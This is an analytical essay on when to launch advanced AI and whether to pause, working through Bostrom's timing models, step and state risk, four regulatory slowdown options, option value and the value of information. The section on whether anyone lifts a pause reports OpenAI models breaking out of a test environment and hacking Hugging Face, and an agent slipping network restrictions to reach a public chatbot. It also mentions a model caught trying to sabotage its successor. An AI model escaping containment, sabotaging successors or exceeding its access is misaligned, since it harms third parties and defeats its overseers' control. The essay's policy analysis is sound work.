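Suppose the risk that launching AI causes a catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. For a person with an average of 40 years left, who has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 20%, after about nine years. Someone who cares about all future generations misses the benefits of waiting only if something else destroys civilisation first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, the best time is when the risk reaches 1%, after 39 years.

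A higher starting risk makes the wait longer, but it doesn't change the risk at which to stop waiting. Insisting on waiting until the risk is zero is a mistake unless waiting does no harm. It is also a mistake to launch today just because people die every day, since another year of research may save more lives than are lost by waiting.

Applying this rule to the LessWrong numbers gives extreme results. A risk that falls from 50% to 30% over 66 years shrinks by about 0.8% a year. At that rate, someone who counts only the living should accept any risk up to 76%, and so should launch in 2034. If waiting costs 1% of the prize every 66 years, as the author assumes, and research continues at the same rate, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 2%. That takes about 420 years, so the author's own premises imply a date long after 2100.

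This simplified model assumes that one decision-maker controls a single launch and knows both rates, which do not change. It also gives no value to the years people live while they wait. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) balances the same two dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. This led Binder to worry that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, because a technique that made a launch somewhat safer could persuade such people to launch sooner.

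### Bostrom's timing models

Bostrom's basic timing model also accounts for the years people live before a launch and the small yearly risk of death that remains after a successful one. The table shows how long it is best to wait before launching, for different levels of starting risk and rates of safety progress, if only people alive today are counted.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
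|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Very fast and very slow progress in safety research can both favour an early launch. If research removes the danger quickly, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it achieves nothing, waiting doesn't make the launch any safer. The optimal wait is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

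Bostrom then changes how the model values years of life. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the basic model gives a best wait of 9.4 years. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best wait rises to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries that a launch could bring matter less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 years if extra years of life become less valuable the more of them a person has. In that last version, the risk at launch is still about 21%.

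His next models allow the rate of safety progress to change. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he expects a "safety windfall" when artificial general intelligence (AGI) first exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. He doesn't define AGI precisely. In one scenario, AGI already exists and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for another five years, and 2% a year after that. If the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5%. If the starting risk is 80% or more, the best pause is 6.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 2%.

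If AGI is years away, reaching it faster can be the better choice in these models. Suppose AGI would normally take five years, with the risk falling by 5% a year until it arrives. With a starting risk of 50%, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise arrive. This result assumes that somebody can speed up development without creating new danger, apart from the lost years of safety work. Bostrom summarises his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says that they don't by themselves support any particular policy.

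He also adds safety tests that more dangerous AI systems are more likely to fail. The best plan then makes the launch date depend on the test results instead of fixing it in advance. In one scenario the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another they shorten the average wait by about two years and raise the average risk by 1.5 percentage points. The tests improve the expected outcome in both scenarios, because they allow people to launch sooner when the system looks safe and wait longer when it doesn't.

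The best length for a pause also depends on death rates before the launch. In the scenario where AGI already exists and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds when AGI arrived. It would be about 15 years for people who discount later years by 1.5% instead of 3%. But near-AGI systems might make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, which would favour a shorter pause.

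Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off, who include the old and the sick, would also favour an earlier launch. He considers the view that nobody gains much from living past about 70, which would favour a much later launch because the young would have the most to lose. He rejects it because people may dislike the illness and loneliness of old age rather than the extra years.

### Objections to the timing models

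Häggström is appalled that some versions of the model favour launching immediately despite a 95% risk. In the basic version, this happens only when safety research makes no progress, so waiting can't help. Häggström also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. If he is right, the model assigns the wrong values to people's lives, and the best launch date could be much later.

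One reader calculated that if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the basic model favours launching while the risk is still 32%, at which point people can expect to live another 774 years on average. The reader objected that waiting a few decades could bring the risk close to zero. But many people alive today would die during the wait, so this is an objection to counting only the life expectancy of people alive today, not to the calculation.

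Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, and that using a million years would make immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. The basic model's formula doesn't support the second claim. With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the best wait would fall only from 9.4 to about 9.1 years, however long people lived after a successful launch. A longer life means people lose more by dying, but they lose the same amount whether they die waiting or in a failed launch.

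A further objection is that the wait might never end. If people reran the model every year for everybody then alive, the result might always be to wait another three years. This wouldn't happen if safety research went as expected, because the highest risk at which launching makes sense would stay the same while the actual risk fell towards it every year. Bostrom does worry, though, that if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades, each new group of them may put off the launch again.

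Several readers asked how likely it is that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates how such a breakthrough would change the best launch date, but he doesn't estimate its probability. We need that probability to get a best date from his models.

His basic model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. At its death rate of 2.5% a year, about 205 million of the 8.2 billion people alive today would die within a year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76%. If the rate stayed at 0.76%, the best wait in the model would be almost 20 years instead of nine. The real rate starts that low because most people aren't old, but it climbs as they age, so a realistic answer lies between the two.

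When only people alive now count, the same correction raises the score of the two-year delay from 80.8 to about 83.7, because about 1.5% of people would die during the delay instead of 5%. The correction weakens Bostrom's case for short waits, but his general results about fast and slow safety progress still hold.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

Bostrom's models treat the launch as a single event. But AI systems can be dangerous before anyone builds superintelligence, and slowing down means living with those systems for longer. Mountaineers face a similar problem, because each stretch they climb is dangerous and so is each day they spend high on the mountain. Climbing more slowly adds days without reducing the number of stretches.

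Researchers call the danger that builds up over time *state risk*, and the danger that comes with each advance *step risk*. Suppose a company will make ten advances that each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, and also faces a 0.1% risk every month. If the advances take 18 months, these risks add up to about 11.8%. If they take 36 months, the total rises to about 13.6%, but it falls to about 8.6% if safety researchers use the extra time to halve the risk of each advance. A slowdown therefore reduces the total risk only if the extra time is used to lower the risks.

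The economist Li Gan models both kinds of risk in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the modeled transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control.

Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't already. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^−*H*. A probability of 75% corresponds to *H* = 1.386.

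Suppose the company stops advancing for a month at the very start but continues its usual safety research. A month of research lowers all later hazard by about 8.3%, which corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.0861 a month, while the existing AI adds hazard at a rate of 0.00235 a month. The rate at which a pause reduces cumulative hazard is therefore

$$0.0861 \times 1.386 - 0.00235 \approx 0.117 \text{ per month}$$

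A one-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Later pauses reduce it less, and from month 15.9 onwards they increase it, because by then the existing AI is very dangerous and few advances remain that the new safety knowledge could make safer. If the company used the computing power freed by the pause for safety research, a pause would remain worthwhile until month 16.7.

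Bostrom prefers a late pause, but in Gan's main scenario the earliest pause is best, because Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that everything it discovers stays useful. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge stops being useful on later systems, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves to month 9.2. Even so, waiting until then lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than starting at once. Anyone arguing about when to pause should therefore say how much better they expect safety research to become.

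Gan's numbers are judgements made for an example scenario, not measurements. The 75% risk comes from the AI Futures Project, which also suggested that careful regulation might reduce it to about 40%. Gan represented that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would reduce the risk to exactly 40%. Citing the model as evidence that a year's pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40% would therefore be circular.

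Lower estimates of the risk make a pause less valuable but don't change when pausing stops helping. If the risk at full speed were only 10%, and safety research just as productive, a pause at the start would save about 0.009 of cumulative hazard per month instead of 0.117. Pausing would still become harmful at month 15.9, because the danger of waiting and the danger ahead would shrink in the same proportion.

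### Four ways to slow down

The scenario's figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The paper proposes four options for American regulators. It generally recommends starting with a simple option and moving to more demanding ones, but choosing only one of the two in the middle rows of the table.

| Option | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
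|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | Quick and simple to introduce | Hard to combine with safety research on the same computers |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Inspectors can check it, and it treats companies alike | Gains most of its time early, when there is less danger |
| Limit on the AI used for AI research | Only models trained at least nine months earlier | Has more effect if progress is very fast | Inspectors must decide what counts as AI research |
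| Limit on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Slows companies only when that lowers the risk | Needs competent assessors whom nobody can pressure |

The safety research has to be public because regulators would struggle to distinguish it from work that makes AI more capable. A company that used the share meant for safety research to improve its models' capabilities would then have to give the results to its competitors. The paper describes a limit on risk as ideal if governments carried it out well. Such a limit would also encourage companies to choose safer designs, or to withdraw a model caught trying to sabotage its successor.

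A limit of 1% a month allows a high cumulative risk of catastrophe. If three companies each operated at that limit for 18 months, there would be about a 42% chance that at least one caused a catastrophe. The paper calls the threshold "enormously high" and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

Gan compared rules like these under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares lowered the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause that moved computing power into safety research lowered it by 21 to 68. A limit could raise the probability by as much as 24 points or lower it by as much as 74. Requiring companies to use older models for research could raise it by as much as 12 points or lower it by as much as 36.

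Each proposed slowdown needs its own probabilities. It would be a mistake to oppose all slowdowns because some could raise the risk, or to support them all because a limit on risk might lower it by 74 points. The LessWrong calculation covers only a pause that lasts 66 years and never fails, so it would be wrong to treat it as a case for pausing in general. It would also be wrong to treat Bostrom's fourteen dangers as an argument against every pause.

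Bostrom distinguishes between kinds of pause. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its own lead on safety work, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But leads currently last only a few months. An international ban could last much longer, but is also more likely to become permanent. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that the United States could gain about a year by acting alone, while an international agreement might gain years or even decades.

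### The build-up of unused computing power

A common objection to a pause is that computers and algorithms would keep improving during it. Developers could then use everything they had accumulated to make a sudden leap when the pause ended, which might be more dangerous than steady progress. The AI Futures Project calls this unused capacity "dry tinder", and its plan for an international agreement includes a way for countries to destroy one another's AI computers if the agreement collapses.

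However, faster progress after a pause can also reduce the danger, because the company spends less time with each dangerous system. In Gan's scenario, suppose the company pauses for 12 months at the start, learns nothing about safety, and then uses its additional computing power to catch up. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but moving faster afterwards removes 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls by almost five percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability instead, because the system that exists by then is too dangerous to keep for another year.

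This result assumes that an advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. Gan acknowledges that if rushed advances are more dangerous, catching up could add risk. Rushing seems likely to cause trouble in practice, since people who move quickly have less time to notice a problem before the next system arrives. But nobody has measured how much more dangerous a rushed advance would be.

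Regulators can also limit how fast companies catch up. Computing power quadruples every year in Gan's scenario, so a company that waits a year can repeat its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Gan calculates that if the company spends the first year entirely on safety and then follows this plan, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the main scenario assumes. Customers would lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years and receive nothing for the first 30 months.

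The objection therefore weakens the case for a pause with no limits on what follows, but it isn't a reason to reject every pause. In the running example, the two-year delay carries an average risk of 15%, and it remains better than full speed unless the build-up of computing power adds more than about 3.4 percentage points to that risk.

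## Keeping options open

The two-year delay in the running example lasts for two years whatever happens. Suppose instead that people find out after one year whether safety research works. If it does, they wait for the second year, which cuts the risk to 10%. If it doesn't, they go ahead at once, and a good transition is worth 99 because it comes only a year late. This plan has an expected value of

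$$0.5 \times (0.9 \times 98) + 0.5 \times (0.8 \times 99) = 83.7$$

The fixed delay is worth 83.3, so being able to choose after the first year adds 0.4, which is the option value of the flexible delay. This value disappears if nobody can lift the pause once it has begun, because people then have to wait through the second year even when they know that waiting is pointless.

### Three conditions for option value

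An option has value only if people will learn something before they choose, the choice will still be available then, and somebody will act on what they have learned. Whether a plan meets these conditions is often debatable, but it is a mistake to credit a plan with flexibility when one of them fails on the planner's own assumptions.

Keeping the option to stop is useful only if what people learn could change their choice. In the example, stopping after a failed first year gains 0.8 points if the second year would also have failed, but loses 9 if it would have cut the risk. Stopping therefore makes sense only if the chance that the research works has fallen below about 8%. Results that lowered it from 50% to 20% would be informative but wouldn't change the decision.

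The later choice can be lost in two ways: the countries taking part could be unable to end the delay, or unable to continue it. We have assumed that the risk falls only if the delay lasts for both years. If the countries fell out after the first year and had to end the delay, it would be worth 79.2, which is less than full speed. So being able to continue adds 4.5 points to the plan, while being able to stop adds only 0.4. The worry that a pause would never end and the worry that it would collapse too soon are both about the second condition.

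Officials may also keep the pause even when they know that the research has failed, perhaps because nobody wants to be blamed if something goes wrong after it ends. If there is a 50% chance that they lift it, the option value falls to 0.2. An open-ended pause may be more likely to become permanent than one with an expiry date. If leaving out the expiry date adds more than about half a percentage point to the chance of never building advanced AI, the fixed delay is better.

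### Irreversible choices

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that if we will learn more later, the usual comparison of average benefits overstates the value of irreversible projects because it leaves out option value.

Suppose a dam would bring benefits worth 3 in each of the next two decades. The valley it would flood is worth 2.5 this decade if left wild. Next decade the wild valley will be worth either 5 or nothing, with equal probability, depending on whether scientists find a use for a plant that grows only there. Building now is worth 6 in total and never building is worth 5 on average, so building now is the better of those two options. Waiting a decade is better still, because we can then keep the valley if the plant is useful and build the dam if it isn't. Waiting is worth 2.5 this decade and an average of 4 the next, for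 a total of 6.5.

If engineers could remove the dam at no cost and restore the valley, building now would be worth 7, and there would be no reason to wait. The reason to wait is that the dam is irreversible, and this applies even to someone who doesn't mind risk. Building now can still be better if the immediate benefit is large enough. For example, if the wild valley were worth only 1 this decade, waiting would be worth 5 and building now would still be worth 6.

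In this example only the dam is irreversible, but in AI policy some of the possible losses on both sides may be permanent. Nobody can undo human extinction, which is a reason to wait before building dangerous AI. Regulation can also be hard to undo, which is a reason to wait before regulating. The legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality* that regulatory regimes tend to be "stickier" than people expect. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented.

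Removing regulation can be just as hard to reverse as adding it. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea. Winter and Bullock objected that such a ban would be hard to undo, since only 27 bills became federal law in 2023. They would let Congress override state laws once it has decided what should replace them.

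When both choices could cause permanent losses, we have to compare the size and probability of each loss, because Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result doesn't determine which choice is better. In the running example, a permanent ban on advanced AI loses 70 points compared with full speed, and a catastrophe loses 100 compared with a good transition. It is a mistake to count only the irreversible loss on one side.

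### Waiting to pass AI laws

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute has used option value to argue against passing new AI laws. Responding to the common complaint that technology moves faster than the law, he argues in *The Value of Waiting* (2025) that when a technology is new, it is often better to see where problems arise than to rush to catch up. He borrows the idea of a "real option" from finance, which is the right to invest later without an obligation to do so. This right is valuable to a company, and the ability to regulate later is valuable to a government for the same reason.

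This is better than comparing a law passed now with no law ever. Rinehart also denies that waiting leaves the public unprotected. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already relate to AI, and notes that agencies can use their existing powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

We can test the argument with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the harm a law addresses is real. Passing the law gains 10 if the harm is real and loses 4 if it isn't. If legislators wait until they know, they avoid passing a mistaken law but may lose part of the benefit.

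| Policy | Harm is real (40%) | Harm is not real (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the law now and keep it | 10 | −4 | 1.6 |
| Pass it now and repeal it if it is mistaken | 10 | −1 | 3.4 |
| Wait, with all the benefit still available | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Wait, with half the benefit still available | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait, with 30% of the benefit still available | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |

If *s* is the share of the benefit still available later, waiting is worth 4*s*, so it is better than passing a permanent law now if *s* is more than 40%. But a legislature may be able to repeal a law it passes. If repeal limits the loss from a mistaken law to 1, waiting is better only if *s* is more than 85%. If there is an even chance that legislators would manage to repeal a mistaken law, the threshold is about 63%.

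Whether a law can wait therefore depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A law against biased hiring software might do most of its good even if it came two years late, though it wouldn't help the people who missed out on jobs in the meantime. A law meant to prevent a catastrophe does no good if it comes after the catastrophe. Rinehart writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", but detecting a danger only helps if it leaves enough time to prevent the harm.

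Waiting also helps only if legislators act once the evidence comes in. Suppose 70% of the benefit would still be available then, but there is only an even chance that they would pass the law. Waiting is then worth 1.4, slightly less than the 1.6 from passing the law now. The figure of 27 bills in a year makes such inaction quite plausible.

Rinehart counts the flexibility a government loses by regulating, but not what it may lose by waiting. Counting both weakens his conclusion. He may still be right about many state bills, since he objects mainly to rushed state laws and thinks the federal government should deal with speculative risks. But he needs to argue, for each harm, that most of the benefit of regulating will still be available later and that someone will act then. His reasoning also counts against a long federal ban on state AI laws, which would take away the option he wants states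 to keep.

### Building the capacity to regulate

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, also want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but they want governments to use the time to prepare. They make four assumptions:

- AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
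- Because it will matter for national security, governments will have to oversee it to some degree.
- Building the institutions to do that will take years.

They recommend that governments protect AI company employees who report dangers, test advanced models, help secure them against theft, hire far more experts, and require AI companies to report on their models. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times as much funding as its American counterpart.

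These measures could strengthen the case for waiting by making legislators more likely to act in time. In the last example, waiting was worth 1.4 when legislators had an even chance of acting in time. If better information and more expert staff raised that chance to 90%, waiting would be worth 2.5, which is more than passing the law now. Preparation also helps people learn whether the harm is real, since a regulator that receives no reports may find out too late.

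The gain in this example is 1.1 points, so preparation is worthwhile if its drawbacks are smaller than that. Winter and Bullock say that the burden on AI companies would be negligible, and that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit. They are convincing about the burden of reporting, since a rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. Winter and Bullock accept that independent audits would be more work, though still not much if the rules were well designed.

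The risk that the government will abuse its new powers is harder to dismiss. Bullock describes the worry as giving the government a hammer and hoping that agencies "will not start hallucinating nails". If the new capacity creates a 20% chance that the government passes the law even when the harm isn't real, the value of waiting falls from 2.5 to 2.0, still higher than the value of passing the law now. The chance of such a mistake would have to be about 38% for passing the law now to become the better choice. But some abuses would be far worse than an unnecessary law. A 2% chance of an abuse that loses 50 points would cancel nearly all the gain from preparing.

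Because of this concern, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic. It seems to them that the government punished the company over a contract by misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They add that a government might need to use the same powers quickly in a real emergency. They therefore favor measures that improve a government's ability to protect people without giving it much more power to threaten them. Testing models fits that description well, but the power to order a company to change its models does not.

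Even harmless measures may not produce good decisions if politics interferes. A reader of Bullock's article pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 that ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which has often dealt with technology companies. The reader thought this would make it very difficult to build an expert staff. Another reader liked the distinction between building the capacity to act and deciding when to use it, but thought deciding would be harder.

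One solution is an "if-then" rule, which takes effect automatically when an event specified in advance happens. It doesn't rely on anyone having the courage to act, but it may have the wrong trigger. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. That makes the trigger more accurate, but the rule then depends on somebody deciding to act.

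Their fourth assumption can also count against waiting. If it takes five years to build a competent regulator and the dangerous systems arrive in two, the option won't be ready in time, and a crude law now may be better than a good one later. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures are more likely to pass, so supporters of stricter rules should back them anyway. This is sound unless passing the measures makes legislators feel they have done enough.

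The case for reporting, testing and hiring still holds, because these measures are cheap and hard to misuse. The broader claim that the argument for preserving options is "overwhelmingly strong" is weakened. For measures that give governments more power, it needs further premises about how likely abuse is and whether the government would use the power when it should.

### The option to slow down

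The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 applies the same idea to the speed of AI development. It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling that speed, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, so that no company has to do it alone (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

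The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, complains that many opponents ignore the distinction between building the tools for a pause and pausing now. Saying that a pause now would be premature doesn't answer the letter, because a person can buy a fire extinguisher without believing that the house is on fire. A relevant objection would be that the tools would be expensive, wouldn't work, or would make a harmful pause more likely.

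Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed, says that making sure the option exists "is obviously good". If a careful person is deciding alone and gives up nothing to get an extra option, it can't harm them, since they can ignore it. But governments, companies and voters will share this option, and some of them may use it badly.

In the running example, suppose that without these tools nobody can delay, so the world goes at full speed and gets 80. With them, governments could choose the flexible delay, worth 83.7. If there is a 60% chance that the tools are ready in time and then a 50% chance that governments use them well, the option adds about 1.1 points. A 1.6% chance that the tools lead to a permanent ban would cancel this gain. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy signed the letter while promising to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". On these numbers, the letter's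 supporters need to take that danger seriously, though if the delay were more useful, it would take a higher chance of a permanent ban to cancel the gain.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, criticises the letter for the opposite reason. The letter says that society may need to buy time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Soares thinks that security measures would be futile against AI that is rapidly improving itself, and doubts that oversight would solve the problem. If he is right, people would learn little in a few extra months that could make such AI safe. He still welcomes the admission that society may need time, because society could address the risk by not building such AI at all. Using the option for that purpose would require tools that can sustain a much longer halt.

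The most detailed assessment of the letter comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster innovation. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues examine the letter's three claims. The first, that companies are close to fully automating AI research, has some empirical support, though they couldn't tell how much automation would speed up progress. They judge the second, that automation would be seriously risky, to be plausible but hard to test. The third is that being able to slow down is a good response, which they think depends on how governments do it.

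Fist and colleagues propose an if-then rule with thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crosses one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power towards serving customers or making AI safer. Overall progress could still be faster than it was in 2026. Less is lost by slowing the dangerous research this way, because the resources go to something else of value.

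Two of their other criteria are that each measure should be cheap or clearly beneficial even if automated research never becomes dangerous, and that it shouldn't create a regulator that people are likely to misuse. Their 23 recommendations include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a data centre where outsiders can verify what the computers are doing. The United States could then check whether China was keeping to an agreement without having to trust it.

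Supporters of preparing ways to slow AI development can best answer the worry that governments will be tempted to use them by pointing out that governments already have ways to intervene. If AI causes a serious accident, voters may demand action, and politicians without a precise tool may use a blunt one, such as a ban on new data centres. Preparing a targeted slowdown could therefore make a harmful one less likely. Whether it would do so often enough to outweigh the added temptation to intervene is a matter of judgement.

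The main gap in the plan is that Fist and colleagues don't say where the thresholds should be. They leave that to later analysis and ask how long, if progress remains exponential, policymakers have to decide. There may not be much time, since OpenAI says it aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028.

The letter's request is still defensible, provided that governments choose measures like these, which are cheap and hard to misuse. The letter doesn't support a slowdown today, and signing it doesn't commit anyone to one later.

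### Whether anyone lifts a pause

OpenAI halted some of its work twice in 2026, which gives a little evidence about what happens after a pause begins. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen security and extend monitoring.

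By 18 August that pause had ended, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It checked other work case by case, and prioritized safety research when moving projects to more secure systems. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

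The second halt followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the agent's training run, then stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. The halt ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* describes the tighter controls that came with the restart.

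Both halts meet the three conditions. OpenAI learned something about its security, was still able to resume, and did so. The halts are evidence against the view that a pause never ends once it starts. Laplace's rule of succession would give a 75% chance that OpenAI lifts its next halt, but two halts by one company within a few months are a poor sample.

A voluntary pause is more likely to end too soon, because the company loses money every day it waits and its rivals may not be waiting. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. The second incident came less than five weeks after OpenAI announced new controls to keep risky work off the internet. OpenAI had evidently not found every gap, though this doesn't prove that resuming in August was a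 bad decision.

OpenAI was also answering a fairly easy question, since engineers can find out within days whether they have closed a hole in a network. It may take years to find out whether safety research can make superintelligence safe, and experts may disagree about the results. A pause that depended on that answer would be much harder to end at the right time.

We can't infer from OpenAI's halts whether a government would lift a pause. OpenAI was itself harmed by waiting, could inspect its own systems, and needed nobody's permission to restart. Officials who lift a pause may be blamed for any later accident, while most of the harm from keeping it falls on other people. They would also have to rely on companies or inspectors for information, and several governments would have to agree on when to end an international pause.

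In one recent case, the US government restricted advanced AI and then relented. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and then restored access. But those controls restricted the use of finished models, and the administration could ease them on its own. Congress would have to pass another law to end a pause it had written into law, unless the first law included an expiry date or let officials end the pause.

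## Deciding which information is worth having

Being able to choose later is valuable only if people learn something first, so it matters what they try to learn. Foundations, companies and governments pay for forecasts and studies of AI, and opponents of new rules often ask for more research before anyone acts. The value of this research depends on how likely it is to change someone's choice and how much better the new choice would be.

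### Calculating the value of information

Suppose someone in the running example could find out for certain, before choosing, whether safety research during the two-year delay would cut the risk. If it would, they would delay and get 88.2. If it wouldn't, they would go at full speed and get 80 instead of the 78.4 from a useless delay. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 84.1. Without the information, the best choice is the delay, at 83.3, so the information is worth 0.8 points.

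The general formula for the value of perfect information is

$$VPI = \sum_{s} P(s)\,\max_{A} V(A,s) \;-\; \max_{A} \sum_{s} P(s)\,V(A,s)$$

*s* is a possible answer to the question, *P*(*s*) is its probability, and *V*(*A*, *s*) is the expected value of option *A* if that answer is true. The person chooses after learning the answer in the first term and before learning it in the second. No study of the question can be worth more than the value this formula gives.

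Real studies are sometimes wrong, so they take a few more steps:

1. List the possible findings and the probability of each.
2. Update the probabilities of the outcomes for each finding.
3. Choose the best option again for each finding.
4. Average the values of those choices, weighted by how likely each finding is.
5. Subtract the value of the best choice without the study.

A study might give the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. A favourable result raises the chance that the research works from 50% to 80%, which makes the delay worth 86.24. An unfavourable result lowers the chance to 20%, which makes the delay worth 80.36, still slightly more than full speed. The person delays either way, so the study is worth nothing.

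If the study is right 90% of the time, an unfavourable result lowers the chance that the research works to 10%. The delay is then worth 79.38, so the person switches to full speed, which is worth 80. A favourable result makes the delay worth 87.22. The average of 87.22 and 80 is 83.61, which makes the study worth 0.31. Full speed is better only when the chance that the research works is below 16%, and an unfavourable result lowers it that far only if the study is right more than about 84% of the time.

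These calculations, like the formal definition in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), assume that people make the best use of what they learn. London and Mohseni (2025) point out in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that the standard guarantees about the value of information also assume that a person's options are fixed and their values settled. They prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility too. For example, someone might be unable to decide whether an AI civilisation would have value, and so think catastrophe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 80. They would gain 0.35 points by settling the question before choosing between full speed and delay.

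### Two common mistakes

People often value information because it is interesting or because it reduces uncertainty. The table compares several studies of whether the safety research would work. The middle column shows how much uncertainty each study removes on a standard statistical measure, where 100% means certainty.

| Study | Uncertainty removed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 28% | 0 |
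| Two independent studies, each right 80% of the time | 46% | 0.35 |
| Right 90% of the time | 53% | 0.31 |
| Detects 30% of failures and never gives a false alarm | 17% | 0.24 |
| Always right | 100% | 0.8 |

The study that detects only 30% of failures is right just 65% of the time, but it is worth more than the one that is right 80% of the time, because when it detects a failure, the person can be sure that delay is useless. Two studies that are worthless separately can also be valuable together, because two unfavourable results lower the chance that the research works to about 6%, which is low enough to change the decision.

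The opposite mistake is to call research worthless because it would barely move the average estimate. A consistent person never expects a study to move their estimate on average, because if they expected it to rise, they should have raised it already. With the study that is right 90% of the time, the estimate will end up at either 90% or 10%, which average to the original 50%. The same objection would apply to a study that is always right. A study can also be worth doing when its most likely result would change nothing. The study that detects 30% of failures has an 85% chance of leaving the choice as it was, and its value comes from the other 15%.

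### Whether better timelines would change anyone's plans

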